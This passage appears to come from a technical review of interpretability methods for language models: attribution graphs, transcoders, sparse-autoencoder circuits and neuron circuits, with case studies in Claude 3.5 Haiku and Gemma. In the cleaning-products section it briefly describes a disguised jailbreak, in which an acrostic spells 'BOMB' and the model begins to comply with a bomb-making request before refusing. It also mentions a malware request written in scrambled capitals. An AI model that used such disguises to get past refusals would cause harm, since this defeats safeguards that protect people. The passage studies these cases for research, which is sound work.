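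In deep networks the gradient can also be very noisy. Relevance patching, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RelP*, replaces it with a coefficient $\rho$:

$$E \approx (z'-z)\,\rho$$

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, using rules designed to make the shares add up to the output. The method treats attention weights and layer-normalisation denominators as constants, treats a smooth activation function as multiplication by a constant, and splits the credit for a product equally between the two factors.

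The choice of attribution rule affects the scores that gates receive. Suppose a SwiGLU neuron's gate and up value are both 2, so its activation is 3.52. Gradient times activation assigns 4.36 to the gate and 3.52 to the up value, which sum to more than twice the activation. Relevance propagation assigns 1.76 to each. These scores sum to the activation, but setting either factor to zero would remove the whole 3.52, so each input to a multiplicative AND gets half the score that ablation would give it.

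Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching and attribution patching with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the GPT-2 names task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching. The second prompt in each pair only swapped the two names, so the comparison gives little evidence about the components that detect a repeated name. On a grammar task in Pythia-70M, a very small open model, relevance patching found feature circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

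### Ranking sparse autoencoder features

Marks and colleagues turn such scores into a circuit. One of their tasks is to choose between "has" and "have" after a singular or plural subject, and $m$ is the difference between the log probabilities of the two verbs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the activations at each attention layer, MLP layer and point in the residual stream as a sum of autoencoder features plus the reconstruction error. The sum equals the original activation, so the model's output doesn't change.
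2. Run a pair of prompts that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and estimate the effect of every feature and every error term.
3. Average each effect over many pairs and keep the nodes whose average is far enough from zero.
4. Estimate the effect that passes along each connection between the remaining nodes, and keep the large ones.

Keeping the error terms leaves the model unchanged at the start of the search and shows how much of the behaviour the features fail to explain.

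The scores can miss features that matter for gating, for two reasons. First, a feature with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, because $z'-z$ is zero. If the pair is "bleach and ammonia" and "bleach and a sponge", the bleach feature scores zero even though the warning depends on it. Second, the third step averages over pairs before discarding anything, so if an input raises $m$ on half the pairs and lowers it on the other half, as an input to an exclusive-or might, its effects cancel and the step drops it.

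The resulting circuits are small. About 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on the grammar tasks in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. Explaining half the performance with neurons instead of features took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. This comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are, because an error term is a whole vector but counts as one node, and removing the residual stream's error terms severely damaged the model. "Neuron" here also includes the coordinates of the residual stream, so the comparison isn't a clean test of MLP neurons. The evaluation also left out the first third of each circuit, since early features respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different ones.

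Marks and colleagues chose circuits small enough to label by hand, for sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have". The circuit in Pythia-70M has 86 nodes and the one in Gemma-2-2B has 223, and each accounts for only 21% of the performance. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the beginning or end of the clause about the teacher. Both kinds feed into features that promote the matching verb form. "Plural subject" and "the clause has ended" could plausibly be the two inputs of a gate. However, the sentence pairs vary only the first, so the boundary features presumably passed the threshold because they also carry some information about number. Pairs that vary where the clause ends would test the second input properly.

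### Separating the weight from the activation

An effect measured on one prompt may not hold on another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an autoencoder feature for Polish surnames that activates some feature after an MLP layer. One measurement can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames would sometimes fail to, because the connection runs through thousands of neurons whose slopes change with the prompt.

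A transcoder replaces those neurons. Let $d_i$ be the direction that feature $i$ adds to the residual stream and $e_j$ the direction that activates a later feature $j$. At the same token position, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only the activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is a fixed weight that one can calculate without running the model. If the weights from the bleach and ammonia features to a later feature are 0.8 and 0.7, and the later feature's bias is −1, then either input alone at strength 1 leaves the later feature off, while both together at strength 1 give it an activation of 0.5. One can therefore read an AND from the weights if nothing else contributes to the later feature.

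Inputs at other positions contribute through an attention head, so their contribution is multiplied by the attention weight and by the matrix that the head applies to what it copies. To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature and keep its few largest contributors. They then find the contributors to those, keep only the strongest paths, and merge the paths into one graph. At the bottom of the graph, multiplying $e_j$ by every token's encoding shows which tokens activate a feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

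Researchers trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features, so replacing the MLP with a transcoder did not make the features harder to interpret.

Because a transcoder feature applies its threshold to a weighted sum, it can't follow every rule. Ameisen and colleagues give a short proof. Let $s(A,B)$ be the sum before the threshold. Then

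$$s(1,0) + s(0,1) = s(1,1) + s(0,0)$$

If the feature is active with A alone and with B alone, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. A single feature therefore can't compute exclusive-or, although a single SwiGLU neuron can. A transcoder would have to represent such a neuron with several features, so a researcher would see a more complicated circuit than the model contains.

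### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues apply this idea to a whole prompt with a cross-layer transcoder, which lets one feature stand for a concept that the model repeats layer after layer. With ordinary transcoders, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder put them all in layer 1. The ordinary transcoders' graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other in turn over several layers, which the cross-layer graph left out. If the model really does this, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

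Building a graph goes as follows:

1. Run the prompt and replace each MLP layer's output with the transcoder's version plus the error. Hold the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at their values on this prompt. The output is now exactly the model's own, and every feature's sum before its threshold is a linear function of the features before it.
2. Choose a target, which can be an output token or a feature, and trace backwards. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the source's activation times a weight that adds up all the routes through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. A feature's incoming edges add up to its sum before the threshold.
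3. Do the same for each source, back to the words of the prompt. Error terms have no incoming edges, so the trace stops there.
4. Prune the graph. Take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these values, the influence of one node on another along all paths is $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$. Keep the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains.
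5. Group features with the same role on this prompt into "supernodes", by hand.
6. Test the main connections by changing features in the original model.

In the fourth step, for example, if bleach supplies 60% of the input to a combining unit and that unit supplies half the input to the output, the path adds 0.3 to bleach's influence. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Because the method uses absolute values, pruning keeps strong negative connections as readily as strong positive ones, as long as both connected units are active.

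Ameisen and colleagues report several measures of how well the graphs match the models. They trained the small 18-layer model for research.

| Measure | Model or sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same next token with every MLP layer replaced and no errors added back | 18-layer model | about 50% |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Normalised reconstruction error | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
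| Completeness: share of the nodes' input that comes from features and words, not errors | one prompt, 18-layer model | 0.80 |
| Replacement: share of the influence from prompt to output that passes only through features | same prompt | 0.61 |
| Rank correlation between influence in the graph and the effect of ablation on later features | 20 prompts | 0.72 |

Ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 for completeness and 0.37 for replacement on that prompt, so the cross-layer design mainly helps trace a path from input to output without meeting an error term.

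The correlation of 0.72 is only partly independent evidence for the graph, because the ablations held attention fixed, as the graph does. Ameisen and colleagues point out that under this condition the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph. Effects further along are a better test, and they match less well. When the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the results were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each further layer. The researchers also often had to push features to a negative multiple of their normal activation before the output changed much. No text produces such values, so a successful test with them is better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

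### What a graph of one prompt leaves out

Suppose the graph for the advertisement has edges of 1 from bleach and 1 from ammonia to a feature for toxic gas. The transcoder's activation function outputs the sum if it exceeds the feature's threshold and zero otherwise. With a threshold of 1.5, the feature needs both cleaners to activate, while with a threshold of 0.5, either is enough. The edges are the same either way, so we can't tell from the graph whether removing ammonia would have turned the feature off.

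To predict whether removing one input will turn a feature off, one can subtract that input's edge weight from the feature's total input and compare the result with the feature's threshold. This prediction holds only if nothing else changes. The concept of ammonia, for example, may be spread over several input features, and each can keep the target feature active when another is removed. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature for that word that was active on all of them. Grouping such features by hand helps, but the result then depends on which features are included in the group.

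Vetoes are harder to find. An inactive source has $a_s = 0$, so all its edges are zero. The graph for a sentence about a bank loan will not contain "river", however strongly a river would have changed the meaning of "bank". In a sentence about a river bank, "river" turns off the finance feature, so the graph leaves that feature out. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* likewise computes effects only for features that are not zero. Ameisen and colleagues' remedy is to compare two prompts, one with the suspected veto and one without, and to include features that are active on either, but this requires already having a particular veto in mind.

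Could one find vetoes in the fixed weights instead? A large negative weight from "river" to "finance" would be a good clue, but most weights are interference between features that share directions by accident. Even among extremely large positive weights in the 18-layer model, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by scaling each weight by how often its two features occur together:

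$$w_{s\to t}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

In a perfect veto, an active source feature always turns the target off, so $a_s a_t$ is always zero. The filter therefore gives the connection a score of zero and removes it along with the accidental ones.

Graphs that hold attention fixed also omit conditions that act only through the attention weights. For the sparse model that closes strings, such a graph would contain the "quote type" but not the "quote detector". Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in Haiku. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph linked the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but did not show that the preceding "Aunt" mattered. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, it linked the answer "B" to the option marked B but did not show how the model chose 1945. One could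 score pairs of features by how much they raise the attention between two positions, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

The errors can also outnumber everything else. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

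### A mechanism that was already known

GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behaviour to particular MLP neurons, which raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares this account with an attribution graph for the same model. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which matched the model's next token 59% of the time with an average of 79 features active. They built a graph for the 1711 sentence, selected the features that most influenced the ten most likely answers, and measured which outputs those features promote for about a hundred starting years.

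The graph showed features that promote larger numbers, and it didn't require the laborious experiments of the earlier study. But the strongest feature for the answer "18" mostly promotes numbers above 60 regardless of the starting year, so it promotes 62 even when the starting year is 1790. Another has an effect only when the last two digits of the starting year are between 06 and 14, and it promotes roughly 10 to 30. A third works only for 11, like an entry in a lookup table. Other features have no obvious counterpart in the earlier account. One promotes even numbers after odd ones and is also active before the second half of phrases like "pros and cons". Another promotes multiples of 5, and another promotes small numbers, which is wrong for this task.

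The narrow features could add up to a greater-than rule if other features cover other starting years. Goodfire suggests this but didn't test it, and says it is unclear why what activates some features doesn't match what they promote. The difference from the earlier study may come partly from using a single sentence, since a search that starts from 1711 will favour features that are active for 11, while the earlier study combined results from many prompts. A transcoder, which has to keep few features active, may also break one general rule into many special cases. If so, the gating inputs and combining units found in a transcoder may not correspond one to one with anything in the model.

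### Learning links from many sentences

CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) present in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoids depending on one prompt. It records the features at two layers over thousands of sentences and looks for the weights $A$ that best predict the later features $Z_j$ from the earlier ones $Z_i$:

$$\min_A\; \lVert Z_j - A^\top Z_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

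The second term pushes most weights to zero, and the remaining ones become the links. Each sentence needs one forward pass and no interventions.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 small transformers with known circuits. It made an average of 3.16 errors per circuit, where an error is a connection that must be added, removed or reversed to match the known circuit. Most of its errors were missed connections. A gradient-based search averaged 2.98 errors with integrated gradients and 3.61 without them. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per circuit, while the gradient-based search took 49 seconds with integrated gradients and 34 without.

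These tests used the models' own components, whereas autoencoder features have no known answer to compare with. In GPT-2 small, over 8,551 sentences from linguistics publications, CircuitLasso linked a "hunger or thirst" feature to a later feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suspect that it appears only because the two features occur in the same sentences. They also question a path from "eating food" to "hunger", because people are hungry before they eat. That objection seems weaker, since a model may well infer hunger from text about eating.

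A linear fit also can't identify the rule. Suppose bleach and ammonia each appear in half the sentences, independently, and the averages are subtracted first. Leaving aside the penalty, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5 for both an AND unit and an OR unit. For exclusive-or, both weights are 0, so the method misses the inputs. Yin and colleagues' non-linear version made slightly fewer errors, 2.84 per circuit, but took 3.7 times as long, which removes the speed advantage. They present the links as a map of dependencies rather than exact causal effects. The method is a quick way to list candidates from many contexts, but each candidate still needs to be tested with an intervention.

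### Modules and automatic labels

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, group features before testing them. For a prompt such as one asking for the capital of China, they take the five most active autoencoder features at each token in each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations over the prompt have a correlation above 0.9. Then they delete features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treat each remaining connected group as a module.

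Most of the modules hardly affected the output, but ablating two or three of them usually changed it. To find out what these represent, Deng and colleagues removed one module and amplified another, then asked a question worded differently from those they had used to find the modules. Removing the "China" module and amplifying the "Nigeria" module made the model answer "English" to a question about China's language. The table gives average success rates.

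| Replacement | Facts about countries | Translation | Changing verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, such as China with Nigeria | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation, such as capital with language | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

For countries, this is good evidence that the model holds the country and the requested fact separately and that they together determine the answer. The method mostly fails for verbs. It also doesn't find the unit that combines the country with the requested fact. If that unit becomes active at a later word than either input, it won't rise and fall with them, and the correlation rule will leave it out. If it becomes active at the same word as one of the inputs, the rule will put it in the same module as that input.

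The last and slowest step in all of these methods is deciding what the features mean, which a person has to do. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and no automatic way of grouping features covered all the cases they needed. Deng and colleagues had similar trouble with public descriptions that GPT-4o mini had written from the texts that most activate each feature. None of the modules from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some modules for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland.

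A newer approach uses probe prompts to label the features in an attribution graph. A language model writes a short sentence about each concept in the original prompt, and a program records which features activate on each sentence and groups features with similar patterns. This is faster and easier to repeat than reading thousands of examples. But if each sentence contains only one of the concepts, a feature that needs both bleach and ammonia won't activate on any of them and will get no useful label. The probes should include sentences that pair the concepts, as well as sentences that contain each concept without the other.

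## Cases traced among learned features

Gating sub-circuits seem to make four of the decisions that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku: whether the model knows a person, whether a patient's signs point to pre-eclampsia, whether two cleaning products are dangerous together, and which digit a sum ends in. For each decision, the researchers built an attribution graph, grouped its features by hand, and changed some of the groups in the original model. Showing that inputs interact requires running the model with each input on and off, and the four cases differ considerably in how close they come to that.

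### Whether the model knows a person

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and wrote that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. When asked the same about Michael Jordan, it wrote "Basketball".

Haiku has a group of features for the target concept, "I can't answer this", which are also active when the assistant questions the premise of a request. In the graph for Batkin, these features receive direct input from features that are generally active in conversations between a user and the assistant, so "can't answer" seems to be the default. "Unknown name" features also feed into the group, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. Michael Jordan's name activates "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The proposed rule is that "can't answer" applies in a conversation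 unless a familiar name vetoes it.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this on several questions. (Josh Batson is one of the paper's authors, and Andrej Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher.)

| Question | Normal answer | Change to the features | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Apologises | Raise "known answer" | A seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Lower "known answer" | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
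| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Raise "unknown name" | Still no refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Says it can't name one with confidence | Raise "known answer" | Makes something up |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a famous paper he did not write | Lower "known answer" a lot | Refuses |

The Karpathy result helps explain an error that the model made without any intervention. The known-answer features were weakly active on that question, apparently because the name is familiar, and they suppressed the refusal even though the model lacked the correct answer.

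These runs are good evidence that the known-answer features can prevent a refusal. The other half of the rule is that the conversation supplies a default refusal for them to override, and the evidence for this comes mostly from the graph and one change of prompt. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside a conversation, Haiku continued with "Pickleball". It guessed where the assistant had declined, as the rule predicts. But removing the conversation format changes many features at once, and the question was also worded differently. A cleaner test would keep the original question about Batkin, turn off only the conversation features, and check whether the "can't answer" features become less active.

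The failed refusal in the third row, which Lindsey and colleagues list among their unexpected results, is harder to interpret. A strong veto could produce it, because the known-answer features were still active and may have kept "can't answer" low regardless of what the unknown-name features added. Another possible explanation is that the unknown-name features have little effect. Comparing a run that raises "unknown name" and lowers "known answer" with one that only lowers "known answer" would distinguish the two explanations.

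The interventions also had to be quite strong compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism.

### Familiarity features in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their study covers far more examples than the one on Haiku. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs taken from Wikidata, a public database. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the names in between. These labels are approximate, because a model may get a fact right by chance or may have learned only facts that it wasn't asked about.

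They then looked at sparse autoencoder features at the last token of each name, and scored each feature by

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of names on which the feature is active. A feature active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. The score for unknown names is the same difference with the sign reversed. A feature could do well just by detecting famous basketball players, so Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name. They also threw out any feature that was active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens.

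The features that best separate known from unknown names came from the middle layers. In the smaller model, a feature for known names is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and one for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the features for unknown names were active more often and those for known names less often.

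To test whether these features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma made it refuse almost 100% of the time, for all four types of name. Raising the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. They also edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, so many of this model's ordinary refusals depend on that direction.

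The push was about twice the size of the whole residual-stream vector at those layers. A push that large could disrupt a model in ways unrelated to familiarity, so it matters that Ferrando and colleagues compared it with equally strong pushes on ten random features at the same layer. The Haiku experiments also required a strong push, and the same comparison would make them more convincing.

The two studies agree that familiarity affects refusal, and Lindsey and colleagues present their results as corroborating the other study. However, raising the unknown-name feature made Gemma refuse a question about a well-known basketball player but did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The studies used different models and different kinds of feature (from an autoencoder in Gemma and a transcoder in Haiku), and they raised the feature by different amounts. Any of these differences could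 explain the disagreement.

Certain attention heads normally move facts about a person from the name to the end of the question. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-name direction reduces these heads' attention to the name, so it may interfere with recall as well as promote refusal. The Haiku graphs could not have included this effect because attribution graphs hold attention fixed.

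In the Gemma study, Ferrando and colleagues showed that one feature causes refusals. They changed only one feature at a time, so they did not test for gating, in which the effect of familiarity would depend on a second concept. They repeated the work on Gemma 2 9B and on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found similar patterns with weaker effects.

### Whether a patient has pre-eclampsia

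Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous complication of pregnancy in which blood pressure rises. Lindsey and colleagues described a patient to Haiku without naming the condition. She was 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about. It chose "visual disturbances", and its next most likely answer was "proteinuria", or protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia.

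Several features that respond to discussions of pre-eclampsia were active, including some that respond most strongly to the word itself. In the graph, they receive input from features for pregnancy, high blood pressure, abdominal pain, headache and abnormal liver tests. Pregnancy contributes the most, followed by blood pressure, and the others contribute much less. Features for rival diagnoses, such as cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), were also active.

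When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, features for the associated symptoms switched off. The model's most likely answer became a question about decreased appetite, which fits the runner-up diagnosis, a gallbladder problem. Random damage would be unlikely to produce such a sensible question.

However, the intervention changed the combining unit and left its inputs alone, so it shows that a representation of pre-eclampsia led to the question, but not how pregnancy and blood pressure produced that representation. A doctor would treat those two as an AND, since the diagnosis requires both. For the weaker signs, addition would be reasonable. If headaches were three times as common in patients with pre-eclampsia as in similar patients without it, a headache should add $\ln 3$, about 1.1, to the log-odds of the diagnosis, regardless of the liver test results, as long as the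 signs are otherwise independent. The natural hypothesis is therefore mixed, with two required inputs and several that add support.

One could test this by giving the model four versions of the patient, pregnant or not and with high or normal blood pressure, and recording how strongly the pre-eclampsia features activate each time. Switching the pregnancy and blood pressure features on and off in the original prompt would show whether they cause that activation. If the rule is AND, high blood pressure should have very little effect on the pre-eclampsia features when the patient is not pregnant.

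The graphs for other patients were less clear. For a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the breathlessness and swollen ankles. Features for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, also promoted the answer, but they received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other. Asking about chest pain would help with that, but the model may have suggested it for another reason.

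### Whether two cleaning products are dangerous together

The clearest example of AND behaviour is Haiku's response to a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku refuses, but it will write the advertisement for either product alone. The researchers traced the refusal back from the word "I", because Haiku is trained to begin refusals with "I apologize". Then they ablated the main groups of features in the graph and recorded the model's answer at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token.

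These answers alone can't establish an interaction. If each product added separately to the log-odds of a refusal, the total might be positive only when both were present, and at temperature 0 that would look like AND. Testing for an interaction would require comparing the log-odds of a refusal in the four cases or, better, the activation of whatever feature represents the danger.

Ablating features in the prompt with both products doesn't show whether ammonia would matter without bleach. A better test would be to switch on the ammonia features, at a normal strength, in a request about bleach and a sponge and in one about soap and a sponge. If the model combines two concepts, features for a toxic mixture should activate only in the request about bleach.

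Another refusal in the same paper comes closer to such a test. When a user directly asks for bomb-making instructions, features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, and these lead to a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues compared this with a disguised request, in which Haiku had to spell "bomb" from the first letters of four words and then explain how to make a bomb. The model wrote "BOMB" and began to comply before it stopped.

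The features for making a bomb were not active on the word "BOMB". When the researchers activated one of them there, at ten times the strength it had later in the same answer, the model could refuse immediately. They also tried early features that respond to bombs more generally, at a range of strengths. These raised the probability of refusal from almost nothing to 6%, but never made it the most likely outcome.

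This looks like AND, in that one input did little and the combination did a lot. But the model already had the "bomb" input, since it had just written the word. The request for instructions, which came earlier in the prompt, seems to have been missing at that position. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that attention failed to bring the two together. The missing control is to activate features for the request at the word "BOMB", without directly activating the combined feature, and see whether the combined feature comes on.

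The model may follow a different rule after it recognises a danger. Using the transcoder's fixed weights, the researchers worked backwards from a general "harmful request" feature and found many features for particular harms that feed into it. They also built graphs for 200 harmful prompts from a public test set and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. Presumably any one kind of harm can be enough, which would make this stage closer to OR. Average influence over many prompts does not test this, because it does not show what two kinds of harm do together.

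### Which digit a sum ends in

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The graph contains two parallel routes to the answer. One uses rough sizes and ends in a feature for sums near 92. The other uses last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the routes single out 95. The pair feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and its proposed rule is AND. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

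Here behaviour alone is enough to establish that the inputs interact. Consider four sums in which only the last digits change:

| | Second number ends in 9 | Second number ends in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | 36 + 59 = 95 | 36 + 54 = 90 |
| First number ends in 1 | 31 + 59 = 90 | 31 + 54 = 85 |

Changing the last digit of either number alone changes the sum's last digit from 5 to 0, but changing both leaves it at 5. The choice between 5 and 0 in these sums is therefore an exclusive-or, which additive contributions cannot reproduce. The bleach and ammonia case doesn't rule out an additive rule, because one could give the right answer every time.

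The argument doesn't show where the digits interact. A model could add the numbers as whole quantities and read the last digit off the total, with no feature for any pair of digits. The evidence for a pair feature comes from plots of each feature's activation on 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that responds only to endings of 6 and 9, in either order, would be active on 200 of them. The plots include every combination of last digits, far more than the other three cases have. But the plots still rely on changing the prompt, so an earlier part of the model could be combining the digits and passing the result to the feature.

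The same pair feature is active in many texts that are not arithmetic problems, including a table of astronomical measurements in which the model has to predict when an observation ends. The intervention used another such text, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature is active just before the year. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so the year of publication should end in 5, and Haiku predicts 1995. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the original feature alone also changed the prediction, mostly through the features for the sum that it activates.

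The feature was found on a bare sum but also controls the year in a citation, which strongly supports its label. But the researchers again replaced the combining unit itself. In the original sum, one could replace the features for "ends in 6" with features for "ends in 9" and leave the pair features alone. If the account is right, the feature for 9 and 9 should activate without being set directly, and the answer should end in 8. Doing the same with the other number, and then with both, would complete the test.

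The underlying mechanism could be different. Lindsey and colleagues cite a study by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add partly by combining rotations, much as one adds hours on a clock. A transcoder might make such a rotation look like a table of separate entries.

### How typical these cases are

| Decision | Inputs | Proposed rule | Intervention | Result | What remains unshown |
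|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model know this person? | A conversation with a user; a familiar name | Can't answer, unless the name is familiar | Raise or lower "known answer" features | Invents a sport for Batkin; sometimes hedges about Jordan | Whether the conversation features supply the default |
| Does the patient have pre-eclampsia? | Pregnancy, high blood pressure, several weaker signs | Probably AND for the first two, with the rest adding support | Suppress the pre-eclampsia features | Asks about decreased appetite | What the input features do, separately and together |
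| Are the products dangerous together? | Bleach; ammonia | AND | Name one product instead of two; ablate feature groups with both present | Writes the advertisement for either product alone | Whether the two concepts interact inside the model or only add up |
| Which digit does the sum end in? | One number ending in 6; one ending in 9 | AND | Replace the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 | Predicts 1998 instead of 1995 | Whether the separate digit features activate the pair feature |

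The last digit is the only case in which an interaction is beyond reasonable doubt, and much of the evidence for it comes from the arithmetic itself. In the other three, the researchers showed that particular features contribute to the decision, which is a real but weaker finding. None of the four cases includes runs that set both input features independently.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. The cases they published are successes, which they call a biased sample. They present each case as proof that a mechanism exists in a certain context, and even then it covers only a small fraction of what the model does on the prompt.

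A quarter is therefore the share of prompts on which the researchers were satisfied, not the share on which the graph was right. It is also not an estimate of how many of the model's decisions use small gates, because decisions that depend on a few strong features make readable graphs, while those that depend on hundreds of weak ones, or on attention, tend to be among the failures.

Some of their precautions limit wishful thinking. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of an intervention, and they tried to take those measurements only after settling on a case. They also treat changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence, so the change from 1995 to 1998 counts for more than a drop in a neighbouring feature. However, they did not register their hypotheses in advance or compare graphs blind.

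Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on it. But anyone can use the library announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) to build attribution graphs for several open-weight models. They could then run the missing tests on pregnancy and blood pressure, or on bleach and ammonia, in a model that others can check. A negative result there would not refute the account of Haiku, since two models can learn different ways to reach the same answer.

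## Finding sub-circuits among a model's own neurons

To build an attribution graph for an open model, someone must first train a transcoder for it, and whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into error nodes. A model's own neurons need no further training and leave no error, because the model computes with them. Most researchers had still given up on neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three reasons: neurons are active on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from one layer to the next, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, seem to be spread over many neurons. In 2026 several groups tried neurons again, partly because learned features had also proved to have serious faults.

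### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

Marks and colleagues needed around 50,000 neurons to explain half of Gemma-2-2B's performance on grammar tasks, but only about 500 features to explain most of it. Arora and colleagues, at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, trace this gap to two choices. One is what to count as a neuron. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the matrix $W_2$ has mixed the activations together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before $W_2$, which made the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

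The other choice is the attribution method. Integrated gradients still gave somewhat larger circuits for neurons than for features, so they switched to relevance patching, which needs one backward pass instead of ten. The whole procedure is short:

1. Take 300 pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measure the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.
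2. Score every neuron at every token position by its estimated effect on that difference, averaged over the pairs.
3. Keep the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit.
4. On 40 new pairs, fix all the other neurons at their averages and measure how much of the logit difference remains. Then fix the circuit's neurons instead and leave the others free.

Faithfulness is the fraction

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

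where $m(M)$ is the full model's average logit difference, $m(C)$ is the difference with only the circuit's neurons free to vary, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the difference with every neuron at its average. If these were 4, 3.8 and 0.5, the circuit would score 0.94. The reversed run uses the same fraction, and there a good circuit scores close to 0.

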